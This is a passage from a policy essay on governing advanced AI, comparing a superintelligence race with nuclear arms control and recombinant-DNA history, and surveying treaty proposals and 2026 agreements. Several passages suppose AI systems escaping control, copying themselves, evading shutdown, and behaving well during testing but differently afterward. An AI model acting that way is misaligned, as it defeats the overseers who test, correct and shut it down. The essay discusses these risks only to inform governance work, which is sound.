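If *p* is 0.1, racing while the rival holds back is worth 90, more than the 60 each country gets if both hold back. If the rival races, racing is worth 36 and holding back is worth only 18. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and each gets 36 when both could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever *p* is below 0.4.

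Above 0.4, racing alone is worth less than 60. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should now hold back too. But 40(1 − *p*) is always twice 20(1 − *p*), so a country that expects its rival to race should still race. This is a *trust dilemma*, in which both sides want to cooperate and each needs enough confidence in the other. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

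(1 − *p*) / (4*p* − 1)

| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Value of racing alone | Value to each if both race | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 36 | No amount is enough |
| 0.3 | 70 | 28 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 8 | 9% |

Even weak inspections might provide enough confidence at *p* = 0.8. But at *p* = 0.1, knowing for certain that the rival was holding back would only make racing more tempting, so an agreement would need both inspections and a penalty greater than 30, the amount a country could gain by cheating.

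Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma. They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over every other country. If so, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for the country that built it too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because the system would have to improve extremely fast to gain that advantage before rivals could respond. Methods that controlled an earlier version might fail on a much stronger one, and developers in a race would have little time to find new ones.

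Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They think a non-negligible chance that the race leads to loss of control, war or the end of a country's own political system is enough to make racing a bad choice. In the example above it is not enough, since racing is still the better choice at *p* = 0.3. The results differ because Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about survival, and such a state would value dominance only slightly more than a safe balance. If holding back together were worth 95 instead of 60 in the example, racing alone would no longer be the better choice once *p* passed 0.05.

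The other dangers of racing also make restraint more attractive. A 25 percent chance of losing control and an independent 20 percent chance of a ruinous war together give a 40 percent chance that racing ends in disaster, which just reaches the threshold under the original numbers.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of the technology. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their superintelligence would escape, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, an outcome they consider just as bad. A government concerned only with national survival would then go ahead. But if inspections could convince the leaders that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent, they would do better to stop.

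Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections. They agree that governments would struggle to verify limits on all AI, but think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centers. They concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. Algorithms have improved quickly since they wrote.

The example also assumes that a second racer does not raise *p*. Katzke and Futerman argue that competition leads developers to neglect safety, so *p* would probably be higher with two. If *p* is 0.3 for a lone racer and 0.7 when both race, a country whose rival is already racing gets 12 by joining and 14 by staying out. It would do better to let the rival win than to join and make both hurry, though few governments would find that easy to accept.

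### When governments disagree about the risk

Suppose American leaders think *p* is 0.1 and Chinese leaders think it is 0.6. The United States will race no matter what China does. China would hold back if it trusted the United States to do the same, but it knows the Americans will race, so it races too. By its own estimate, China then gets 16 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. The United States expects 36 from the race, so it would also gain from an agreement that both sides kept. But China would know that the Americans expected to gain even more by cheating, so it would demand much stronger inspections than it would from a government that shared its fears.

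Two governments that agree about the danger can still end up racing. When both privately believe *p* is 0.6, each will hold back if it sees at least a 29 percent chance that the other will too. But if each thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other dismisses the danger and will race, both race. Talking may not help, because a country that is behind has a reason to exaggerate the risk, and one that is ahead may call for caution to preserve its lead. Each can dismiss the other's warnings as a negotiating tactic.

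Christiano's coin flip would put *p* at about 0.5, above the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using any such number. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past ones, and poker players can calculate their odds, but nobody has a record of similar events or an exact model for AI catastrophe. Personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Their objection is a good reason not to base a law on one person's figure, but a government deciding whether to race still has to act on some belief about the risk.

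Safety research could undermine restraint that rests only on fear. If two countries are holding back because *p* is 0.5, and a discovery lowers it to 0.3, each becomes better off racing while the other holds back. Without an agreement they can enforce, both race and get 28 each instead of 60. If they were already racing, the same discovery clearly helps them, raising the average payoff from 20 to 28.

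### What rivals have in common

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid nuclear war, and they cooperated a little on safety. In 1962 an American defense official publicly described the locks on American weapons, partly hoping that the Soviets would build their own. But each government also relied on the danger of nuclear war. The United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies overran Western Europe, so it did not want Soviet leaders to feel entirely safe.

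The risk that their own AI will escape is much less useful to governments than the threat of a weapon, because they can't aim an escaped system at an enemy and it may do as much harm at home as abroad. Deterrence can't remove this risk, but rivals have a stronger common interest in preventing an escape than they had in making nuclear weapons safe. A government could still try to frighten its rival into stopping by showing that it was willing to risk losing control of its AI. But it would be risking its own survival too, and the threat would work only if the rival also believed that loss of control was likely.

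After Hiroshima, nobody had to convince Soviet leaders that the bomb worked. The evidence that people could lose control of advanced AI consists of arguments about training, disputed probabilities and incidents that OpenAI itself can't fully explain. Two governments could look at this evidence and reach opposite conclusions about whether they share an interest in preventing such a loss of control.

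## Is biotechnology a closer precedent than nuclear weapons?

By 1974 biologists had learned to join genes from different species, and some of them feared that they might create a new disease. The case for this danger rested on arguments and disputed probabilities, much as the case for loss of control of AI does now. The biologists stopped certain experiments, agreed on rules, and relaxed them as they learned more. Nuclear history has no comparable episode, and biotechnology also resembles AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in several other ways.

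### How close is the resemblance?

Biotechnology has uses in medicine, farming and industry, and companies do much of the work. It spreads mainly through knowledge. James Giordano of the US National Defense University points out in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (Giordano, 2025) that people can now send genetic sequences and laboratory instructions as files, or hire a distant laboratory to do the work. A small group can modify a microbe, and a contagious microbe can keep causing harm without any further human decision. AI shares all these features to some degree, but it may affect far more of the economy, which is why Patel prefers to compare it with industrialization.

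The table scores the three technologies on the nine enabling conditions. Biotechnology here includes biological weapons.

| Enabling condition | Nuclear weapons | Biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little military value | No | Mostly | No |
| Separable civilian use | Partly | Hardly | Hardly |
| A scarce material | Yes, fissile material | No | Partly, chips |
| Slow spread | Yes | Partly, because laboratory skills take years to learn | No |
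| Checkable compliance | Mostly | Hardly | Partly, for chips and data centers |
| State ownership | Yes | No | No |
| Few rivals | Yes, for decades | No | Partly, with two leading countries |
| Mutual vulnerability | Yes | Partly, because an epidemic could return to the attacker | Uncertain |
| Harm required a human decision | Yes, apart from accidents | No, once a germ is spreading | No, if a system escapes |

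AI scores the same as biotechnology on separable use, state ownership and human decisions, and the same as nuclear weapons only on military value. But military value probably matters most. Nixon could renounce biological weapons largely because his generals had little use for them. Biotechnology is therefore a good guide to how AI might cause harm, but not to whether states would give it up. The more useful precedent is how biologists controlled their own research.

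### The moratorium and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, with DNA from bacteria. His student Janet Mertz wanted to copy the combined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg could not be certain the experiment was safe, so he postponed it.

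Two years later Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had an easy way to splice genes and copy them in bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards of this *recombinant DNA*, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to other viral DNA or to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Many scientists objected, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that all of them observed the moratorium.

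About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide what to do next. Donald Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, describes the meeting in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). About 60 of the scientists came from abroad, including the Soviet Union. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing to publish nothing until the meeting ended. The organizers limited the discussion to safety, leaving out military uses and the genetic engineering of people.

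The scientists still argued fiercely. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the strict categories that one panel proposed, and Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, urged his colleagues to use *biological containment*, which meant working with microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might sue the scientists after an accident and warned that the government would want a say. That night the organizers wrote a statement that allowed most research to resume with precautions suited to the risk, but kept some experiments off limits. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against it.

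An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes them. Each experiment needed a level of physical containment from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. It also needed a level of biological containment from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to check the bacteria's safety by feeding them to animals.

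The guidelines became looser as the evidence improved. By 1977 specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. In January 1978, virologists meeting in England judged that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. NIH relaxed its rules in December 1978 and suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. A European experiment later supported this decision. Researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to other DNA, and none of the combinations they tested was as infectious as polyoma DNA alone.

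Competition also helped loosen the rules. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how European scientists pressed NIH to change them. French authorities had approved an experiment in a P3 laboratory that American rules allowed only in a P4 laboratory, and a British scientist, John Tooze, told an NIH hearing in 1977 that Europeans were already doing work that Americans could not. The evidence did justify looser rules in this case, but governments would feel the same pressure to loosen rules on AI even if the evidence supported strict ones.

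### Why biologists could restrain themselves

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. NIH paid for the great majority of this research in the United States, so it could enforce its guidelines by withholding grants, and Congress never passed a law to regulate the work. Researchers also gave up little during the pause, which lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments.

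Commercial pressure was weak at first but grew quickly. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, who was racing to copy the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues kept working with the results after discovering the breach, though they eventually destroyed them. Someone who observed Boyer's laboratory in those years wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules."

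Companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow the guidelines, but they complied voluntarily, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). They may have had good commercial reasons to do so, since a scandal could have brought legislation. Genentech worked within the rules by using an artificial insulin gene, because copying the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory.

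AI has only one of these advantages, and only in part. A small number of companies train the most advanced models, so their leaders could meet in one room, but many more people can modify the models that some of these companies release. Private investors pay for most of the work, so no public agency can stop a company by refusing it a grant. Companies also face enormous commercial pressure. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Developers, including many who had signed the letter, ignored it.

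The danger that prompted Asilomar also turned out to be a false alarm. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most such work no longer needed regulation. The participants deserve credit for caution, since they could not have known this. But their rules were never tested on a microbe that was both dangerous and easy to spread, and they never had to keep restraining themselves through years of evidence of harm while profits grew.

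### The influenza of 1977

While NIH was deciding how far it could relax its rules, a kind of H1N1 influenza that had disappeared in 1957 came back. The first known cases were in northern China in May 1977, and within a year the virus had spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to related strains before 1957 and still had some immunity. Flu viruses normally change as they pass from person to person, but this one was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer in the years between.

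Nobody has established how the virus got out. Chinese and Soviet laboratories told the World Health Organization they had not been working with it, and the organization thought a laboratory accident unlikely. Another explanation is that a vaccine trial went wrong. The virologist Peter Palese wrote in 2004, citing a Chinese colleague, that researchers had exposed several thousand military recruits to live virus. He acknowledged that there was no hard evidence for this.

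If the vaccine explanation is right, people trying to protect the public caused the outbreak, and the precautions at Asilomar would not have prevented it because the virus was an old natural one. Its descendants kept infecting people until another H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009. An AI system that copied itself between computers could be just as hard to recall. Investigators might identify it more easily by comparing its weights with those of known models, but a developer could still keep quiet about how it escaped.

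### Gain-of-function research

Some scientists give a virus or bacterium new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what nature might produce. Critics of this *gain-of-function* research fear that it could start the kind of pandemic it is meant to prevent. In 2011 two teams made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The American government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017, subject to case-by-case review.

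In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules, but the deadlines passed without new rules being issued, as Reason (2025) reported that September. The White House released them on July 28, 2026. They bar federal money for research that makes a microbe more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Earlier rules applied to a limited list of microbes. The new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research instead, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*.

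AI regulators face a similar choice between limiting training compute and testing what a model can do. But the consequences of research are hard to predict. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Forty projects that the US government suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

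Like the 1976 guidelines, the policy works through federal funding, so controlling privately funded research would take a new law. That gap is tolerable in a field where governments pay for much of the riskiest research, but a similar rule for AI would miss nearly all the leading developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy addresses AI's role in biology only by setting up a group of officials to monitor it.

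It also bars funding for *mirror life*, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known organisms use. Nobody has made one, but in 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had worked toward it, warned that immune systems might not recognize such microbes and urged their colleagues not to create them. Their warning is closer to Asilomar than anything that has happened in AI, though mirror life was easier to give up because no company was selling it.

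### DNA orders and edited babies

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Many compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This *synthesis screening* is biology's nearest equivalent to chip controls, because synthesis turns genetic information into a physical product that somebody has to supply. Screening works only if nearly all suppliers do it carefully. Researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them shipped the DNA.

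In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal grants to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders, but the May 2025 order sent those rules back for revision. In December 2025 Giordano was still recommending a common international standard. Screening will also become less useful as machines that make DNA get cheaper and more laboratories own one, much as better algorithms reduce the number of chips an AI developer has to buy.

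The gene-edited babies of 2018 show how one scientist can break a widely shared norm. After the development of CRISPR, a precise tool for changing genes, many scientists called for a halt to editing embryos that would become children. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV. Several other researchers knew about the project and did not stop it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

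In 2019 some leading scientists called for a second moratorium, this time on editing embryos for reproduction. It had less support than the one in 1974, and some scientists thought it unnecessary. The question was now partly ethical, and experiments could not settle it. American budget laws have kept regulators from considering clinical trials of edited embryos since 2015, but investors have become interested. In 2025 a startup called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Even so, most scientists have avoided editing embryos for reproduction, and one rogue experiment affected only a few children. A single developer who ignored a norm against building uncontrollable AI could do far more damage.

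### Could a treaty ban purposes instead of models?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden ones. Lawyers call this rule the *general-purpose criterion*. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government could not justify storing tons of it. The ban would also cover a biological weapon designed with AI.

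A similar clause for AI might forbid models of types, or trained on a scale, that have no peaceful justification. It could cover a model trained specifically to design plagues, but it would not cover a frontier model with the same ability, because the developer could point to millions of ordinary customers. Scale would not reveal a violation either, since a company has good commercial reasons to train the largest model it can afford. Armed forces also want AI for non-peaceful purposes, so negotiators would have to name the particular hostile uses they wanted to ban.

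Giordano describes a similar problem in biology, where the criterion clearly prohibits a finished weapon but gives little guidance on the general tools and skills that someone could use to make one. He proposes adding an annex to the convention that would list suspicious kinds of activity and be reviewed periodically. An annex for AI would need to be reviewed much more often.

Loss of control fits the criterion worst of all, since no developer intends it. The 2026 gain-of-function policy is a better model here. Under that policy, a researcher who only wants to understand a virus may still lose funding if the work would make the virus more contagious. An AI treaty could likewise forbid training a system that can copy itself and evade shutdown, whatever the developer's purpose. Governments would then need reliable tests for those abilities, and would have to run the tests before the system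 could copy itself or evade shutdown.

### Vermeer's comparison

Michael Vermeer of RAND compares AI with four earlier technologies in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). He thinks the right precedent depends on what kind of AI people end up building. The table lists some of the features he uses to distinguish the four technologies.

| Technology | Serious safety or security risks | Hard to enter the field | Physical assets that governments can control |
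|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | Yes |

If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can track, Vermeer would borrow from nuclear controls, perhaps including an international agency. If it poses little risk, he would leave most decisions to the private sector. The American government did this with the internet, paying for the early research and then handing its main network to private companies in 1995. If AI is dangerous but easy to build, he recommends something like the approach to genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules.

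His cautionary example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. For two decades the American government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Determined foreigners got it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. Some products used deliberately weak encryption to comply with the rules, and people were still finding the resulting security flaws in 2023.

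The rule sensibly allows for more than one kind of AI, but it is least convincing for the most worrying kind, which is dangerous, easy to build and able to run on ordinary computers. That kind has the same three features in the table as encryption. Genetic engineering differs because researchers need cells, equipment and sometimes patients, all of which governments can regulate. Vermeer is right that heavy-handed controls on software could fail again. But Asilomar relied on a small community with similar views of the risk, and he concedes that AI researchers do not agree about the risks of AI, though he thinks a serious incident might change that.

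### Slow experiments and microbes without goals

Biologists had more time than AI developers are likely to get. Almost four and a half years passed between Berg's letter and the relaxed guidelines of December 1978. If AI training became six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 2,000-fold in that time, or more than 100-fold at their lower estimate of threefold a year. The cost of reading a human genome also fell quickly, from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 two decades later, but that is a factor of only about 1.8 a year, and biologists still have to wait for cells to grow and animals to fall ill.

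Speed can help safety research too, since a developer can run thousands of tests on a model in a day. The biologists agreed on temporary rules within eight months of the letter, before their knowledge was complete, and corrected them later. AI companies could do the same if they were willing to start with rules that might prove too strict.

A microbe also has no goals. It may evolve a way through its containment, but it doesn't study the laboratory or plan an escape. Biological containment depended on this. A polyoma virus could not pretend to be harmless during an experiment. Researchers could weaken a strain of *E. coli*, count how many bacteria survived, and expect roughly the same result next time.

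The comparison with biotechnology may hold for some simple AI accidents, such as a program that copies itself because of a badly written instruction. But a system that understood its situation could behave well during testing and differently afterward. NIH could ask for bacteria with a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory, but nobody could certify such a figure for an AI system that was trying to escape.

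## Which lessons from the nuclear and biological cases can still be used?

Most of what made nuclear and biological weapons less dangerous fits AI badly, but people can learn from a precedent without copying it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose policies or institutions to copy, but many take concepts or warnings from that history, or point to bold proposals that governments once took seriously. Hatz argues that the differences between the technologies mainly weaken the case for copying, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

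Her selection of works probably favors this conclusion, because she left out those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory. That would tend to exclude critics who simply reject the comparison, so her claim is worth testing on examples.

### Concepts, warnings and bold proposals

A *security dilemma* arises when one country's efforts to protect itself frighten another into arming. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines this idea with the economics of patent races. In the model, safety research can increase the overall risk, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. The risk is especially high when competitors are closely matched. The nuclear concept was useful even though Stafford and colleagues had to adapt it.

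People who borrow a concept can also borrow its assumptions. Deterrence assumes an opponent who can be frightened, so it is of little use once an AI system has escaped. Hatz counts Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter a race to superintelligence by threatening sabotage, as a successful adaptation. Its critics think it fails because nobody could tell when a rival had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. Differences between AI and earlier weapons can therefore weaken borrowed concepts as well as borrowed templates, although the nuclear vocabulary did help both sides say exactly where they disagreed.

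Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project stole secrets even from Los Alamos. The philosopher Toby Ord argued from this that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build something very powerful, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time. This warning is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only months, while the Soviet Union needed four years to catch up even with stolen designs.

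The bold proposals are harder to assess. Hatz argues that the Baruch Plan and other early schemes for international control make equally ambitious ideas for AI respectable, though they don't make those ideas easier to adopt. In September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crossed certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) compares the campaign to the early nuclear arms treaties, but it is impossible to tell whether nuclear history made these leaders any bolder.

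### An "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal is an AI version of the IAEA, which the heads of OpenAI suggested in 2023. Some of the IAEA's jobs would be much easier to copy than others.

| Function | What the IAEA does | What AI allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Publishes safety standards that many countries build into their own rules | Common tests and incident reports, though tests soon go out of date |
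| Inspection | Measures nuclear material and compares it with what countries declare | Counts of chips and visits to data centers, but no reliable measure of what a model can do |
| Sharing benefits | Helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power | Access over the internet, which a supplier can withdraw, or shared computing centers |

An agency that only set standards could start work soon, because governments can agree on how to test a model without revealing secrets. It would have to revise its tests far more often than the IAEA revises its safety standards.

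Sharing benefits would give poorer countries a reason to join, as it did with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026 proposed regional pools of AI chips. Buyers also want some control. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said it had to be a condition of the sale (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). Plans such as Chips for Peace focus instead on the supplier's power to cut off the buyer.

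Inspection is the hardest function to copy. Hatz finds that most studies of the idea stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than uranium, AI changes faster than institutions do, companies do much of the work on AI, and governments don't agree about the danger. In October 2026 Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, opposed global control of AI in a July interview with the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti.

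The IAEA also has trouble enforcing its findings. When it catches a country cheating, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. This problem would be worse for an AI agency because the countries it most needed to inspect, the United States and China, both have a veto. If they did not join, its inspectors could visit companies such as Mistral in Paris but not the ones building the most advanced AI.

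### A non-proliferation treaty with rules for the owners

*International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes changing the nuclear bargain instead of copying it. Its "NPT+" would leave the most advanced AI to a limited number of countries, as the NPT did with nuclear weapons. Those countries would accept norms about how they used it and share its benefits with everyone else.

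The norms are the main addition in Hatz's NPT+. A country without advanced AI would have more reason to accept its position if the owners of such AI promised not to use it against that country. Hatz presents NPT+ as partly a response to the difficulty of verification, but it has the same weakness as Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion of regulating use, because other countries might notice a violation only after it had hurt them.

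Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a club of advanced countries could deepen global inequality, a complaint that many governments already make about the NPT. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which Hatz reviews, argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. The United States and China have no shared idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. China's leading developers are also spreading the technology by giving away models only months behind the frontier.

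Norms of use do nothing about loss of control, because an operator whose system escapes has not chosen to break a norm. NPT+ would need separate rules on what the owners could build.

### A treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) starts with such rules in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming much more capable until people knew how to proceed safely. People could keep using existing models.

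The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and members would have to declare and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, the ban would have allowed OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) but not GPT-4 (2023). Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. At the 30 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need nearly seven years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban.

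Better algorithms would weaken the draft treaty's limit on computing power. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would come within the limit in about two and a half years. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban closes the main gap in controls on chips, but it would be hard to enforce because a few people with a whiteboard can start work on a new algorithm. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and the Soviet biological weapons program shows how much a determined government can hide from them.

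Members could respond to violations with trade restrictions, then sabotage, and as a last resort military force. Those threats might work against a small country, but against China or the United States they would carry the same risk of war as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A treaty would at least let both sides agree on red lines and inspections beforehand. MIRI concedes that governments don't yet have the political will for this. Its draft makes sense if superintelligence is likely to escape human control, but looks extremely burdensome to anyone who thinks that risk is small.

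### Airlines, medicines and satellites

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear comparison and would rather learn from the bodies that regulate aviation, telecommunications and medicines. These bodies try to make widely used technologies safe and compatible without keeping them scarce.

The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards but can't ground an airline. Governments do much of the enforcing by controlling access to their own airports. In 2021 the American regulator decided that Mexico's oversight fell short of the standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico fixed the problem more than two years later. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has argued that AI companies should likewise have to accept shared safety principles to get access to markets (allAfrica). The European market is large enough that this could work even if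 the United States didn't cooperate.

Telecommunications regulators coordinate radio frequencies so that one country's signals don't interfere with another's. Governments comply mostly because interference hurts everybody. This is a good model for sharing reports of AI incidents, but a poor one for slowing a race, where a government may gain by breaking the rules. Drug regulators make a company show that a medicine is safe and effective before it can sell it. AI regulators could require similar evidence, but a rule that applied only when a system was sold would come too late for one that escaped during training.

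Intelsat, which ran the first global system of commercial communications satellites, offers a commercial model for governing AI, as Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested in proportion to how much they expected to use the satellites, and voted in proportion to their investment. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and at first held a stake of about 61 percent. Later agreements limited any member to 40 percent of the votes, and more than 100 countries eventually joined.

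A company modeled on Intelsat could build frontier AI, with member countries owning shares and receiving access. The United States would keep the largest say, its allies would have a reason not to build rival systems, and a single project would have less need to hurry. But Intelsat had almost no commercial satellite industry to displace in 1964, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic already have enormous sales and investors to satisfy. The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat and founded a rival organization. That did little harm, but a rival project to build superintelligence would recreate the race.

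### What governments and companies have agreed to

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, 2026, is closer to these regulators than to the IAEA. Its signers promise to develop a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use, before a product goes on sale.

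The promises in the Paris Call are loose. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that developers agree to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and that there are no shared limits on risk. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas needing immediate results, but the version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves it out.

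The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call on the first day, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone were on the Dutch government's list a day later, and by November 23 Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but Stanciuc reports that the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. No Chinese developer was on the published lists either, so the Paris Call did not bind the companies that release the strongest open weights, though it did bind Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading them.

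The American government has preferred to leave more to the companies. In September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told Zeff and colleagues that he hears Trump saying the only thing that matters is beating China.

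Two weeks after the Paris meeting, at the Bridgetown summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held their makers to account (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

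Political interest has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. A year is probably enough to agree on testing methods and incident reports, but it is very little time to negotiate inspections that Washington and Beijing would accept. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to complete the negotiations.

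### Waiting for a crisis

People who expect more from diplomacy can point out that nuclear agreement also looked hopeless until something frightened governments. The direct line between Washington and Moscow and the Limited Test Ban Treaty both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis within ten months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, IAEA members took five months to adopt a convention on warning one another about nuclear accidents. A serious AI accident might likewise make proposals that now look unrealistic seem sensible.

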